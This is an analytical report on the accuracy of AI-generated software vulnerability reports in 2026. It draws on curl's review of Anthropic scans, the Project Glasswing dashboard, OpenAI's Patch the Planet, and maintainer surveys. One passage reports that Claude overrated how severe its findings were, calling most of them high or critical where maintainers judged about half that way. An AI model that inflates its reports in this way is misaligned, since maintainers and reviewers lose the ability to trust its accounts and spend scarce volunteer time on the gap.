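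Two scans by Anthropic's models show what the remaining errors look like. The first used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which curl's security team spent several hours examining, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The second scan came from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

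| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| No bug, or a mistaken claim | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

Of the 45 claims in November, 41 (91 per cent) identified a real problem, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities, so most of the errors were overstated findings. Part of the gap arose because the curl team had recently decided to stop counting very unlikely problems as vulnerabilities. The fix proposed in one claim would have introduced the weakness the claim warned about.

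### What outside experts confirmed for Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a much higher confirmation rate for its own programme. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos and other Claude models to look for flaws in important software. Security companies that Anthropic has engaged reproduce a share of the findings, judge how severe they are and write reports for the maintainers. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

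| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside company | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The 94.2 per cent rate applies only to the 17 per cent of candidates that the companies reviewed. The programme gives priority to findings that look serious, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample, and the rate among the rest could be quite different.

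"Valid" also has a broad meaning here. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the rate includes duplicates of known flaws and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. By a similar standard, curl's November scan would score about 91 per cent, close to Anthropic's figure. The companies mainly check whether a bug is real, whereas curl's team also decides whether it endangers users. Both rates can be accurate, but a maintainer who expects 94 vulnerabilities from 100 reports may find far fewer.

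Claude also tends to overrate how serious a flaw is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent valid but confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

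Garrity also doubts the confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic withdraws an entry not only when a finding proves false, but also when it duplicates a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new entry. Garrity's other objection, that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202, is harder to answer. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others it had already found.

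OpenAI has published fewer figures that can be compared. Its March 2026 announcement, *Codex Security now in research preview*, states that false positives from its scanning tool fell by more than half during testing, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90 per cent. A fall by half could be from 60 per cent to 30 or from 4 per cent to 2, which would leave reviewers with very different amounts of work.

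### True reports that wait for a fix

Maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them (629 of 5,087). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. But a report may be correct even if the flaw is unpatched, since maintainers may not have had time to fix it.

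OpenAI runs a programme called Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits. Security engineers review each finding before it reaches a maintainer, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, a page that tracks the work, lists 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them (23 per cent). Another 207 had a patch awaiting acceptance, and the remaining 1,376 (67 per cent) were confirmed but had no patch yet.

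Anthropic's programme sent 63 per cent of its reports without outside review, so the number of true reports in the queue is unknown. Anthropic warns that the unreviewed reports may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, but in other cases Anthropic sent them on its own initiative, leaving the maintainers to check them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May: many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally have before publication, some patches had gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the 90-day period explained less, because it had passed for the more than 1,100 unreviewed reports Anthropic had sent by May.

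Work is also piling up before reports go out. According to the November totals, nobody had reviewed or reported roughly 28,000 candidates. The outside companies had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than had gone to maintainers after review. Some of those were duplicates, but Anthropic says limited capacity is holding up reports of many real bugs. Delay also wastes work, because other people may find the same flaw in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

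XBOW ran into the same limit in 2025. It planted canaries in thousands of software packages and attacked each package repeatedly. It reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding maintainers and sending them the reports.

### Where the burden falls

AI has made vulnerability reports easy to produce, but checking them still takes a lot of work. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and said some now get hundreds at once. Many senders also know too little about the flaw to answer a maintainer's questions, so the maintainer has to work out the details alone.

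When a team receives more reports than it can check, it can miss real flaws even if the share of accurate reports stays the same. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimates that real and worthless reports have both increased about tenfold. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a month. If it receives 100 and 10 are real, it finds all 10. If it receives 1,000 of the same quality and checks 100 at random, it still finds about 10 but leaves about 90 real ones unread. Ellis argues that hiring more people will not solve this on its own, because assessing reports is difficult and easy to get wrong.

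Volunteers do most of this work. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes junk reports as a much bigger problem for open-source projects than for companies such as Microsoft and Google, which can pay staff to assess them. A Linux Foundation survey, covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), found that the largest open-source projects receive the most junk. Their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

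curl's maintainers have tried to limit the load. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, which let them return to other work, and they know of no serious harm from the pause. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that attackers can read those reports too, and therefore keeps serious flaws private. In his view, the team cannot ignore AI-written reports, because some of them describe real vulnerabilities.

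Companies can also check findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 became a report. That ratio gives an idea of how much sorting the six projects would otherwise have had to do, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since the reviewers may have merged duplicates or set aside real but minor bugs.

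Penetration testers describe similar trouble, although the evidence consists of opinions collected by vendors. A survey by Pentest-Tools, which makes testing software, found that nine in ten users of AI-generated findings thought the results needed significant manual validation. Only one in five respondents had a process that could handle 500 candidate findings from a single test. One respondent spent two days sorting 300 findings and judged 250 to be junk, including flaws with invented catalogue numbers. Nobody checked the answers against actual findings, so the survey is better evidence of frustration than of error rates.

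### Changes in accuracy during 2026

Stenberg wrote in the autumn that invented reports had been practically gone from curl since spring, although AI now plays some part in every report the project receives. Many reports include a working demonstration of the problem that the maintainers can run themselves.

Ending the bounty probably contributed by driving away people who were only after money, but it doesn't easily explain why the number of good reports rose at the same time. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better models and tools were another cause. However, this was an informal poll of people who follow him online, and the Linux Foundation's survey suggests that junk reports were still a serious problem for large projects in October.

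Anthropic's confirmation rate rose from 90.6 per cent in May to 94.2 per cent in November, but the two figures may not be comparable. The May figure covers only findings that Claude had rated high or critical, while the November figure covers findings of every severity, and the two groups may differ in how easy they are to confirm.

None of these rates measures how many real flaws the tools miss. In a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, 78 per cent of respondents said fully automated scanners had missed critical vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*, the share of organisations relying entirely on automation fell from 29 to 9 per cent in a year. Cobalt benefits if customers distrust automation, and respondents can only know about missed flaws that someone later found.

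Judging a tool by its usual output can also mislead. Stenberg has said curl may reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner if the findings remain as trivial as the 45 it received in November. Yet in September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The report included a complete demonstration, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours.
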